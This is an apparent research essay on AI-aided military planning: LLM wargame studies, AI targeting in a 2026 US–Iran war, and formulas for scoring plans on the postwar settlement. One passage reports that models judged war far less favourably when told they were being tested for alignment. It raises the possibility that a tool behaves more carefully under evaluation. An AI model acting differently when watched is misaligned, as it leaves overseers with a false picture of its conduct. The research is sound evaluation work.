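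Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran a cleaner test that changed only what the models knew about the length of the game. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was to attack a peaceful opponent, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other side attacked. Every game lasted at most ten periods. War ended 65 percent of games when the agents did not know this limit and all 80 games when they did. Anthropic's Sonnet went from no wars to war in every game.

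Several models wrote out the reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction. In period ten, there is no later cooperation to protect, so each side attacks. Both sides can foresee this, so they gain nothing from restraint in period nine, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Sixty of the 80 wars began in the first period, so knowing which period was last mostly led to earlier attacks rather than last-minute ones.

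Chupilkin also found that public messages reduced the share of games ending in war to 42.5 percent in games of unknown length. But the first attack ended the game, so the models never had a chance to end a war. The setup also resembles a textbook exercise, so the models may have recognized it and reproduced the standard answer.

### Which facts move a model toward war

Chupilkin has also studied what makes a model willing to start a war. For *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025), he wrote 640 versions of a briefing for a national leader and ran each 100 times on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, which rated its willingness to invade from 0 to 100. The versions combined high and low values of seven attributes: the probability of a quick victory, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths, economic damage, foreign condemnation and whether the opportunity was about to close.

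High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high probability of victory raised it by about 23. Each of the four costs lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points, with civilian deaths having the weakest effect.

None of the seven attributes concerned the aftermath of the war. The briefing forecast deaths for the first month only, so a long insurgency could not affect the figures. Three of the five scenarios mentioned who would govern afterwards. One closely resembled Iraq in 2003, with more than 200,000 troops in place and a plan to "install an interim authority". But the plan for a successor government was the same in every version of a scenario, so the experiment could not show whether a better plan would have changed the model's answer.

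In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) repeated the exercise with 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. He used five attributes: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. The stated aim was to change another government's policy, but he did not define success in the prompt or ask how long the change had to last. Probability of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the 20 models.

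The models made half of the 12,800 judgments after reading one extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". With it, average willingness to start a war fell from 20.72 to 7.29 points, and every model's average went down. Civilian victims became the strongest influence on 12 models, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian harm did not clearly increase overall.

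This is a problem for anyone testing whether a planning tool accounts for the peace. If the tool detects that its values are being tested, it may produce a more careful plan than a staff would get during a war. Chupilkin does not take the change as proof of deception, and he tried only one very direct sentence. A buyer could compare plans written with and without such a sentence.

### Changing the prompt and the menu

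A short instruction can also change how a model behaves over a longer game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reuses an earlier wargame in which one model plays eight countries for 14 days. Each country picks from 27 actions. Steps such as opening peace talks score −2, and nuclear escalation scores up to 60.

Asking the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted reduced the average score by 57 percent. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, reduced it by up to 48 percent. Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 percent. Asking the model to work through the problem seems to have helped more than giving it the facts.

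A similar instruction could ask a planner to think about the settlement before it chooses targets. But the study covers one small model with little safety training, and countries still escalated over the 14 days under every treatment. Elbaum and Panter also could not measure whether the countries achieved their national objectives, so a country that did very little could score well and still leave the dispute unresolved.

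In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, some of them newer than Payne's. They gave the models 151 scenarios in thousands of variations and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, or it could threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate most often, in 58 percent of its answers. Depending on the model, between 8 and 23 percent of answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use, and nearly all of those were threats.

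The answers varied between runs, and all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 11 percent, a model chose no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another. A staff that asked a model once whether to hold back could not be sure of getting the same advice if it asked again.

The list of options also left out conditional negotiation, in which a side offers a step in return for one from its opponent. Jensen and colleagues checked the effect by rerunning a sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice. In arms control, the models took that choice in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Nearly all of the eight conciliatory actions in Payne's ladder were one-sided. Models that would not make a concession for nothing might still have traded one, but his game had no way to carry out a trade.

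### Models as go-betweens

Outside wargames, researchers have used AI to look for terms that people on both sides of a real conflict could accept. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), about 120 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part in the joint phase of an AI-supported dialogue. The dialogue produced a set of demands to world leaders that at least 90 percent of the participants on each side supported. Both sides ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. But the participants already worked for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the two governments or the armed groups would have accepted.

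In *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 search published Israeli and Palestinian opinion polls for arguments about eight possible clauses of an agreement, and they checked each argument against its source. An argument that 69 percent of a population supported started with a strength of 0.69. The method then ranks combinations of clauses that both sides might accept, which is close to estimating a bargaining range. A campaign staff could use something similar to estimate which terms the enemy would accept, though a population's views may differ from those of the leaders who have to sign.

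Keeping an agreement is a separate problem from reaching one. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents software that lets any language model play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances but can break any promise. After each round of talks, the software prompts the model to state which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. Researchers can then compare its promises, private intentions and moves. A similar record from a simulated war would help show whether a model offered a ceasefire to end the fighting or to rearm.

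### A campaign plan and its aftermath

The negotiation tools work on terms without moving forces, while the wargames move forces and stop when one side wins or time runs out. Even experiments that examine the damage closely do not track its effects after the fighting ends. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts and measured how often three models struck civilian or dual-use targets and how much civilian harm they accepted. His average measure of accepted harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. This rise is worrying for any settlement that depends on the same population, but the study does not score how the conflicts ended.

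No published experiment seems to have asked a model for a full campaign plan and scored the plan on the war's aftermath. Such a test could give several models the same forces and political aim. One group would be told that success means defeating the enemy's army, and the other that it also includes the settlement. Researchers would compare the targets in each plan, the troops held back, and who would still be able to sign and enforce an agreement. Human staffs could plan the same campaign for comparison.

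Scoring the results would be the hard part. The simulation would have to continue for months or years after the last battle and represent police, ministries, rival factions and foreign guarantors. Experts could rate the plans instead, but they still disagree about how much difference better planning would have made in Iraq, even though they know what happened there.

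## What does the 2026 Iran war show about AI-aided campaigns and political results?

AI software helped the US military choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran. After 38 days the military announced that it had achieved its objectives. Eight months later the United States and Iran were still exchanging fire, and Iran was still obstructing a strait that had been open before the war.

### From the first strikes to stalled talks

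The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of nuclear talks in Geneva. The US called its part of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ayatollah Ali Khamenei and many other senior officials, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US allies around the Gulf. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries more than a fifth of the world's oil.

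Iran rejected a US ceasefire proposal in March. A ceasefire took effect on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed within days, and the US Navy began blockading Iran's ports. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum that Pakistan and Qatar had brokered. It lifted the blockade and reopened the strait. It also set a two-month period for negotiating the remaining issues, according to AFP's *'Progress', say mediators, after Iran-US talks towards ending war* (2026).

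The truce collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait. US forces struck Iran on thirteen consecutive nights before President Donald Trump ordered a pause on 24 July, according to *Iran War Update 7.27.26* (2026), a bulletin from the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA). The United States had also reimposed its blockade, and Trump announced more strikes on 2 August.

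Talks continued through mediators in the autumn. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) describes several days of discussions with Qatari mediators that had ended by 2 November with altered proposals but no breakthrough. By early December Iran was refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz until its seven demands were met, according to Israel National News' *Iran challenges Trump over Hormuz, refuses to back down on seven demands* (2026). On 6 December Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said "There is no trust", but added that diplomacy was still possible. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes the talks as stalled and the fighting as less intense than in the spring.

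### Thirteen thousand targets

US forces chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, the data platform that Denzel's planning team also used in Japan. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, explains that Maven combined intelligence from many sources, identified targets and ranked them. Anthropic's Claude added a layer of reasoning. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Faster warnings also protected aircrews, who learned of threats within two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

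O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis, that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In 1991 the coalition struck just over 150 targets in Iraq in the first 24 hours, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. O'Connor gives a total of 13,000 after a month, but the official count reached that figure slightly later. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 11,000 by 28 March, and CENTCOM reported more than 13,000 on 6 April.

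That is an average of about 340 targets a day. The pace was uneven, with CENTCOM counting about 1,250 in the first 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. US forces engaged about 4,000 of the 13,000 targets in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026).

Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, puts the early rate at around 500 targets a day and calculates that this left just under three minutes to consider each one. Many people can review targets at the same time, so some targets probably got longer. But on the first day a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard facility, and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Arquilla writes that the targeting data dated from before the school opened and that nobody checked it against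 recent satellite images. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

In its fact sheets, CENTCOM measures the campaign by targets struck, ships damaged or destroyed and, in March, combat flights. The Jerusalem Post reported that Cooper announced the 10,000th target in a video and said US forces had destroyed 92 percent of the Iranian navy's largest vessels. A military command would not normally report on diplomacy, but these proxy measures could not have shown whether Iran was any closer to accepting terms.

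In July, Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the designated targets "had been mostly exhausted". O'Connor takes this to mean targets in Iran as a whole, but the original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), refers only to two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz. CDR Salamander's *Squinting at the Iran Decision Brief*, a blog post that quotes Axios at length, adds that Cooper named a return to major combat as a possible next step, to finish the remaining 20 percent of a wider target list. The military had therefore nearly run out of targets for reopening the strait but still had others on the wider list.

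### How the stated aims changed

On 4 March the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, listed four objectives, which the administration repeated in *President Trump's Clear and Unchanging Objectives Drive Decisive Success Against Iranian Regime* (White House, 2026). When the ceasefire began in April, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed three and said US forces had achieved them (*Peace Through Strength*, White House, 2026). Other aims were added and later dropped.

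| When | Aims that US leaders stated |
|---|---|
| Opening days | Trump urged Iranians to "take over your government" and spoke of unconditional surrender |
| 4 March (Leavitt) | Destroy Iran's missiles and missile industry; destroy its navy; stop its allied armed groups from destabilizing the region; guarantee that it never gets a nuclear weapon |
| April (Caine) | Destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy and its defense industry |
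| By July | Reopen the strait; reach an agreement that limits the nuclear program |

Leavitt's list includes two aims that Caine's does not, on armed groups and nuclear weapons. Both depend on what Iran's government does after the bombing. Cooper also left out the nuclear program when he described a "crystal clear" mission to the Senate, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school.

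A reasonable explanation for this is that generals answer for military tasks, and US doctrine separates the military end state from the political one. The administration could have reached the military end state in April and left the political one to its diplomats. But someone still had to define the political end state. In the first week of the war, Kyiv Post's *Trump Lays Out ‘Clear’ Aims for Iran Strikes* observed that Trump had not explained what success would look like in Tehran once the bombing stopped.

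Israel also seemed to want a different outcome from Washington. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Tipping Over Lykke's Stool*, from early March, considers the possibility that Washington wanted concessions from Iran's government while Israel wanted to bring it down. A single campaign would struggle to do both, because a government has to survive to make concessions.

### What killing the leaders did to the chance of a settlement

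An attacker's bargaining leverage comes from the damage it can still do and can promise to withhold. Just Security argues that killing Khamenei on the opening night used up the campaign's greatest leverage before bargaining began. The killing also showed the surviving leaders that the regime itself was at stake. This helps explain why they put up with so much destruction, since leaders who expect to be killed whether or not they concede have little reason to concede.

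The killings may also have left Iran with nobody able to enforce a deal. According to Air Force doctrine quoted by Just Security, US forces have often avoided attacking enemy leaders, partly so that someone would be left to make peace with. Iran still had President Masoud Pezeshkian to sign the June memorandum, but Funderburke (2026), in *Ends Without Means*, doubts that he had much authority over the forces that could break it. Those forces include the Revolutionary Guards, who are separate from the regular army and gained power after Khamenei's death.

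Some of this might have happened anyway. Iran had prepared for the loss of its leaders by dispersing the Guards across 31 provinces and letting local commanders act on their own. That helped it keep fighting, but a force organized this way may also be hard to stop.

Other evidence suggests that the killings did not rule out a settlement. Iran accepted a ceasefire less than six weeks after Khamenei's death and signed the memorandum ten weeks later, so someone in Tehran could negotiate and, for a time, restrain the forces. Nobody knows whether Khamenei would have accepted better terms than his son. Iran could have closed the strait under either of them, and the closure gave it leverage it had not used before the war.

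Distrust seems to have been at least as serious an obstacle. Araghchi complained that whenever Iran negotiated with the Americans, they either started a war or broke an agreement. Iran therefore had reason to doubt any US promise to stop attacking. Iran's recovery also gave Washington cause for concern. Cooper had told senators that Iran would be unable to rebuild its weapons, but Funderburke writes that by mid-July it had restored more than half of its prewar stock of missiles and launchers.

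The memorandum did little to solve this commitment problem. Washington issued waivers for Iranian oil exports on the day of signing, released frozen assets and lifted the blockade. In return, Iran promised to dilute its highly enriched uranium on a schedule that had not yet been set. Funderburke thinks the United States should have withheld these benefits until inspectors verified Iran's compliance. That would have protected Washington but shifted the risk to Iran, which would have given up its uranium and then had to trust a government that had bombed it in 2025 and again in 2026. Smaller, alternating steps would have exposed both sides to less risk.

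Iran may also have expected the United States to tire of the war first, which would have given its government a reason to delay regardless of who led it. In June, both houses of Congress passed an unenforceable resolution against continuing the war. In November, the Republicans lost the midterm elections, and Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to the loss.

### Was there a political end state?

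Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* makes the fullest case that US leaders never settled on a political objective and had no terms ready when their military advantage was greatest. They wrongly assumed that Khamenei's death would destabilize the regime, that Iran would leave the strait open, that the war would not spread to the Gulf states and that military losses would produce concessions. The article describes the operation as "optimized for the opening attack" and not for the struggle that followed.

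That assessment, from July, benefits from hindsight, but some critics raised the problem much earlier. In mid-March, Kasapoğlu asked in a Hudson Institute report, *Toward a Theory of Victory for the War in Iran*, what political conditions Washington wanted when combat ended, and found that officials had given contradictory answers. In *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, Turse (2026) goes further, arguing that Trump achieved none of his stated goals. This seems too sweeping as a military judgment. By Caine's count, for example, US forces had destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air defenses.

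The administration's defenders reply that it limited its aims on purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "This is not Iraq" and called the goals realistic rather than utopian, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Funderburke, who worked in the Biden White House and is otherwise critical, agrees that ending the offensive in April kept the United States out of an open-ended occupation. The US military did not have to police Tehran or run its ministries, but it still needed Iran to stop fighting, and sinking Iran's navy did not achieve that.

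Supporters of the campaign disagreed about when to stop. In *Operation Epic Fury Already a Success*, Pandey (2026), a retired Indian general, wrote in March that the United States had largely met its aims and should finish within three or four weeks. The Centre for Land Warfare Studies in New Delhi published the paper as his personal view. He treated the talk of regime change mainly as a signal to audiences at home and abroad. He thought Washington could negotiate from a stronger position after stopping, and that oil would flow again because Iran needed the money and had no quarrel with most of its customers.

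The United States did stop in April, but the strait remained in dispute. That counts against Pandey's forecast, though he had assumed US forces would leave the strait. Instead, they blockaded Iran's ports.

JINSA's *How This War Will End, If It Ends Now*, from about 1 April, argues that stopping early would be a mistake. It predicts that Iran would keep about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, some missiles and drones, and effective control of the strait, and would gain confidence from having survived. Iran would also still have a capable ally, the Houthis, the armed movement that holds much of Yemen. Much of this proved accurate, and the Houthis launched an offensive in September.

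A correct forecast of what an early end would leave behind does not show that a longer campaign would have done better. The thirteen nights of strikes in July did not reopen the strait, and Cooper advised halting them. JINSA mentions ground forces as an option, but an invasion would have raised the same questions about governing and policing the country as the invasion of Iraq did. JINSA also calls the war's aims clear and unchanged, but its list includes ending Iran's ability to threaten the strait, which was not one of Leavitt's four aims.

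Kasapoğlu supported confronting Iran but wanted the campaign to break the Guards' hold on the state without collapsing it. He points out that a Guards general who lost faith in the regime would need to know whom to contact and what would happen to him afterwards, and that the campaign offered no such route. His proposal comes closer than the others to identifying who might make peace, but he does not show that any such generals existed.

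On the public record, the administration had a military end state and says it reached it. The critics are right that it did not publicly set out terms that Iran could accept and both sides could enforce. A classified plan may have contained such terms, but that seems unlikely given the improvised diplomacy of the following months.

### How much does the AI explain?

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries use these targeting systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not address whether more strikes lead to strategic success. He thinks leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were then surprised by the result in Iran.

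Just Security's account of the targeting gives him some support. Early in the war, planners chose targets for particular effects, but they later put more emphasis on wearing down Iran's forces in general, a kind of drift that Air Force doctrine warns against. Cooper's advice in July points the other way. He judged that further strikes around the strait would achieve little, so at least one commander was not treating a rising count as progress. Trump paused the strikes that week. He said mediators had asked him to, and news reports also mentioned shrinking stocks of munitions.

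Leaders made the same mistake in Vietnam, long before they had AI. O'Connor also compares Cooper's report that targets had run out to remarks by Air Force General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and by Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. Maven may have made the mistake easier to make by supplying more targets and larger totals, but the Iran war alone cannot show how much difference that made.

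Speed may also have affected the bargaining more directly. A list of 13,000 targets lasts 38 days at 340 a day, but more than four months at 100 a day. A slower campaign would have left Washington with more targets it could still threaten when talks began. It would also have given Iran more time to hide its launchers and shoot back, so a commander could reasonably prefer speed. The pace depended on the number of aircraft and precision weapons as well as on Maven.

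None of the published accounts describes anyone asking Maven or Claude to design the campaign, compare possible endings or estimate what Iran would accept. People decided to attack, approved the killing of Khamenei and set the aims. According to Just Security, US military leaders had anticipated that Iran might close the strait, but political leaders rejected the idea. That rejection did not depend on software, and it resembles the failure to heed warnings before the invasion of Iraq.

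The war is therefore fairly good evidence that leaders can mistake military output for political progress, and that faster targeting does not correct that mistake. It is weak evidence about what an AI planner would leave out, because nobody is known to have used one to plan the campaign. It does suggest that omissions could arise from what militaries request. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools to include features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. The same may be true of features that deal with a settlement.

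### Records that would settle more

The most useful document would be the campaign plan as it stood on 27 February. It would show whether the staff had written termination criteria, named anyone in Iran who might accept terms, or prepared for the closure of the strait. If the plan covered all three, the failure came later, when leaders ignored or changed it. If it covered none, investigators would need the White House's guidance to the planners to see whether anyone had asked for these things.

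Maven's records could show which factors raised a target's rank. Investigators could check whether any target, such as a communications link between Tehran and the Guards' provincial units, was moved down the list because Iran would need it to enforce a ceasefire. They could also look for targets recommended by the software that officers removed for political reasons. Many such removals would mean that officers were supplying a consideration that the software lacked.

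Logs of officers' exchanges with Claude would be the most direct evidence about AI planning. If someone asked for courses of action, the logs would show whether the model raised Iran's succession, the Strait of Hormuz or ceasefire terms without being asked about them, and whether its warnings reached anyone senior. If officers asked only about targets, the lack of advice on a settlement would reveal little about the model.

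Investigators could test Feldstein's claim against the president's briefings. They could compare the space given to target counts with the space given to Iran's likely terms, and check whether good weekly totals came just before decisions to continue the war. Iranian records would be harder to get, but only they could show what Khamenei's government would have accepted in February and whether his successors wanted more.

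## How can long-term political aims be written into a planning objective?

The terms Iran would have accepted in February 2026 are still unknown, but an AI planner needs an estimate of such terms before the first strike. It also needs a formula in which that estimate can change which plan it chooses. Designers can build such a formula in several ways, which can be tested on the earlier choice between Plan A and Plan B. Plan A loses 120 points for its days and casualties and has a 0.2 chance of a stable settlement, while Plan B loses 180 points and has a 0.6 chance.

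### A value for what the fighting leaves behind

The most direct method is to add a terminal value, which scores the conditions a plan leaves at the end. Nobody can observe a lasting settlement on the last day of combat, so designers have to tie the value to conditions that hold on that day. Suppose a settlement is worth 200 points and has a base probability of 0.1. The probability rises by 0.3 if most of the police are at work, by 0.2 if somebody has the authority to sign and enforce a ceasefire, and by 0.1 if the water supply works. Plan A leaves only the water running, so its probability is 0.2. Plan B loses the waterworks but keeps the police and the authority, so its probability is 0.6. The terminal value adds 40 points to Plan A and 120 to Plan B, which brings their scores to −80 and −60, so the planner picks Plan B.

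Deciding how much value each condition adds is the hard part. Simply summing the values may also be wrong, since police may not stay long without a government to pay them. Operations researchers can sometimes derive end values from the plan itself. *Model Building Techniques for the Correction of End Effects* recommends a method called dual equilibrium, but warns that it must be widely understood to be widely used. The period after a war rarely follows a regular pattern from which to derive such values, so they will come from judgment or from other wars. Officers therefore need to understand the values well enough to object to them.

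Other gains can also outweigh a terminal value. Suppose Plan D is Plan B with a strike on the enemy's leadership on the first night. The strike saves 10 days and 35 casualties, which adds 45 points, but it leaves nobody to sign a ceasefire, which lowers the chance of a settlement to 0.4 and subtracts 40 points. Plan D scores −55, 5 points better than Plan B, so the planner selects it even after correctly applying its formula to the loss of the enemy's government.

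Another weakness is that the planner gets credit for whatever is true on one day. If the police are at their posts only because foreign troops are guarding the stations, they may leave when the troops do. Designers can reduce this problem by counting only police whose pay and protection the plan covers for the following six months.

### Limits that battlefield gains cannot buy off

A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet before the planner scores it. If a plan must have at least a 0.5 chance of a settlement, the planner rejects Plans A and D and picks Plan B, regardless of how many points a settlement is worth. This suits leaders who can agree on a minimum chance of a settlement but not on its value in points.

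The rule still lowers the best available score, here by 60 points, the difference between Plan B and the best plan without the rule. A well-designed planner would report that figure so that leaders knew how much they were giving up. It might also report that no plan passes. That is useful to know before a war, because it means the force is too small or the aim too ambitious. The staffs working on Iraq never got that answer, because they took the size of the force as given.

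Constraints can also be physical, such as a ban on striking police stations, waterworks or the telephone line between the capital and its provincial commanders. These are easier to check, but they cover only what the attacker does. In 2003 the coalition deliberately spared many Iraqi facilities, and looters then destroyed them. It is therefore safer to constrain the condition itself, for example by requiring half the police to be at work on day 40, and to make the staff show how the plan achieves this.

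An enemy who learns of an absolute ban on striking a waterworks can exploit it by parking missile launchers beside one. A person will need the power to waive the ban, and the planner should record who waived it and why.

The more serious problem is a bad forecast. If the software wrongly puts Plan A's chance at 0.55, Plan A passes, and the software picks it because it is faster. A rule about police would have failed this way in Iraq, because both the planners and the intelligence analysts expected the local police to stay.

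The more plans the software searches, the more likely it is to recommend one whose chance of success it has overestimated. Suppose it generates 1,000 fast plans, each with a true chance of 0.2, and its forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. A forecast must be at least two standard deviations too high to reach the passing mark of 0.5, which happens about 2.3 percent of the time. Around 23 bad plans will therefore pass, and the software will recommend the fastest of them. A staff can reduce this risk by having a different team or model forecast the winning plan again without seeing the first forecast.

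### Ranking the political aim first

Under a strict ranking, the planner compares plans by their chance of a settlement and uses days and casualties only to break ties. Plan B, with a 0.6 chance, ranks above Plan A, with a 0.2 chance, and nobody has to choose a threshold or a number of points.

Forecasts almost never tie exactly, however, so the lower aims would almost never count. A plan with a chance of 0.61 and 5,000 casualties would rank above Plan B, which has 150. Few governments would want that, and no forecast is accurate to the second decimal place.

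The obvious fix, treating chances within 0.05 of each other as tied, can make the planner's ranking circular. Suppose three plans have chances of 0.60, 0.56 and 0.52, with 150, 120 and 90 casualties. The second plan ties with the first and wins on casualties, and the third beats the second the same way. But the first beats the third, because their chances differ by 0.08. The planner avoids this if it keeps every plan within 0.05 of the best chance and then chooses the one with the fewest casualties, which amounts to a constraint whose threshold moves with the best chance.

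A less strict version keeps the scores separate and does not rank the plans. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a separate score for each objective, as Mannion, Devlin and colleagues describe in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Separate scores are enough to eliminate some plans. Plan C, the 60-day siege, scored −310 with a chance of 0.3, so it can be eliminated because it is worse than Plan B on both measures. A person must then weigh the trade-offs and choose among Plans A, B and D.

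### Planning backward from the settlement

Gideon Rose and the RAND researchers want staffs to start from the political result. A staff can do this by working backward and asking at each step what must already be true. Suppose a settlement needs 40,000 soldiers on patrol by day 30, and the ports can land 10,000 a week. Landing must begin by day 2, so the ships have to be at sea before the war starts. A staff that plans forward may not discover this until the third week, when it is too late to land all the soldiers on time.

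Mathematicians have long used a similar procedure called dynamic programming. The computer assigns a value to every possible final situation, then works out the best decision one step earlier, and so on back to the first day. This gives the same plan as a complete forward search with the same objective, so working backward gives the computer no extra foresight. It may help a human staff a lot, because the order of work changes what people pay attention to. If every final situation has a political value of zero, the computer will still work backward from the fall of the capital and leave out the peace.

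The full calculation also grows very quickly. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a given city has water, produce about a million possible situations, and most wars have more than twenty conditions that matter. Designers have to merge or ignore many of these conditions, and in doing so could again leave out the settlement.

Planning for only one ending is also risky, because political aims can change during a war. In Korea, the United States and the United Nations changed the ending they sought twice within months. Planning staff should therefore work backward from several acceptable endings and redo the plan as the war makes each one more or less likely. If they find no path from the present to any of these endings, they should tell their political leaders.

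### Putting the enemy's answer into the model

The methods so far treat the chance of a settlement as a single number, although it depends heavily on what the other side decides. Designers can instead include the enemy's acceptance of terms in the simulated situation, along with fuel and aircraft, and let the simulation branch. The enemy government may accept terms or collapse, and either branch may lead to peace or to an insurgency.

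Suppose the probability of a stable settlement is 0.65 if the enemy's government agrees to terms and 0.15 if it collapses. Under Plan A, the probability that the government survives and accepts terms is 0.1, so the probability of a stable settlement is 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.2. Under Plan B, the probability that it accepts is 0.9, and the same calculation gives 0.6.

With the branches laid out, the staff can see that Plan B's whole advantage comes from keeping a government that will sign, and an expert on the country can question that assumption. If she points out that the leaders expect to go to prison after any defeat, the staff might lower Plan B's chance of acceptance to 0.5. The chance of a settlement then drops to 0.4, below the required 0.5, and a settlement has to be worth more than 300 points for Plan B to win. The staff could then consider offering the leaders exile, an option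 that would never have come up if they had seen only a single number. They can also use the branches to decide which forces to have ready. Under Plan A, a collapse follows nine times out of ten, so the troops for an occupation should already be on their way.

Each branch needs its own probability, and good data are scarce. The University of Birmingham's *Learning from Failure* offers a starting point for the branch with an agreement. It reports that one-third of conflicts within states resume within five years of a peace accord, so about two-thirds do not, which is close to the 65 percent in the example. Wars between states may differ. Conflict researchers do build models with such branches. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting contest in which one team used Markov models, where a country moves between a few states of conflict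 with certain probabilities. But entrants predicted deaths, not whether a government would accept terms.

The enemy's minimum terms are also hidden, and its leaders have reason to exaggerate them. The planner has to consider a range of possible minimums and update it as events unfold, which multiplies the computation again. A planner rewarded for the enemy's acceptance will also recommend cutting off a city's water if that makes acceptance more likely, unless a constraint forbids it.

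### Early signs that stand in for a later peace

Planners can't wait five years to find out whether a plan worked, so they need proxy measures. They usually pick ones that sound sensible. Statisticians have a more disciplined method called the surrogate index, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues developed for programs such as job training in *The Surrogate Index* (2025).

The method combines two sets of data. The first shows how a program changed early results, such as employment in the first months, but doesn't include the final result. The second includes both early and final results for other people, but doesn't record who was in the program. Researchers use the second set to predict the final result from each combination of early results. This prediction is the index, and they use the first set to measure the program's effect on it.

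Athey and colleagues tested this way of estimating long-term effects from early results on a job-training experiment in California. They hid the long-term results for one location, Riverside, and used three other locations to link early results to later ones. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the program's true effect on employment over nine years.

For a war, the early results might be the share of police at work and the share of towns with running water on day 90. Suppose analysts estimate from past wars that having all police at work adds 0.5 to the chance of peace after five years, and that running water in every town adds 0.25. Plan A would have 20 percent of police at work and water in 60 percent of towns, while Plan B would have 90 percent and 80 percent. The estimated chance of peace is therefore higher under Plan B by 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.4.

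The calculation is easy, but it needs three assumptions:

- Nothing else may explain the difference in early results between those who got the program and those who did not. Random assignment takes care of this in job training, but nobody assigns campaign plans to wars at random.

- The program may affect the final result only through the early ones. A plan that kills a revered cleric could leave every police station open and still start an insurgency. With only the two sets of data, researchers cannot test this assumption.

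- Early and final results must go together in the new case as they did in the old ones. Germany's police in 1945 may reveal little about Basra's in 2003.

Hidden common causes are another danger. Police may stay at work in some towns because people there already accept the new order, and those towns may be peaceful for the same reason. Paying police to turn up elsewhere would then raise the index but do little for peace. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, the early measure improves while the final result gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a company's short-term engagement could rise as its customers leave.

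A fall in violence can be a misleading early sign of peace. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) separates short-term from long-term trends in the risk of conflict. When the armed group Boko Haram retreated in northeastern Nigeria in 2015, violence fell, and a planner scoring the first quiet months would have counted a success, but the study's estimate of the long-term risk did not fall.

Technology companies have far more experience with such measures than armies do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that effects rarely change sign over time. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95 percent of 200 tests. In one exception, Facebook removed some quality filters for a random group of users, whose activity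 was higher after a month but lower after two years.

The experts also agreed that a biased index can still lead to the right decision, because choosing between two options only requires ranking them correctly. This is encouraging for the choice between Plans A and B. But large platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year, and their experts still concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Researchers who study war have no such experiments, and Fortna's study of ceasefires had 48 cases. Two months is also a short time to test a peace that should last for years.

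A surrogate index can still be better than the raw proxies. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a business chose which customers to target to raise revenue over 18 months. Choosing by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice, while estimates from the index matched the 18-month results.

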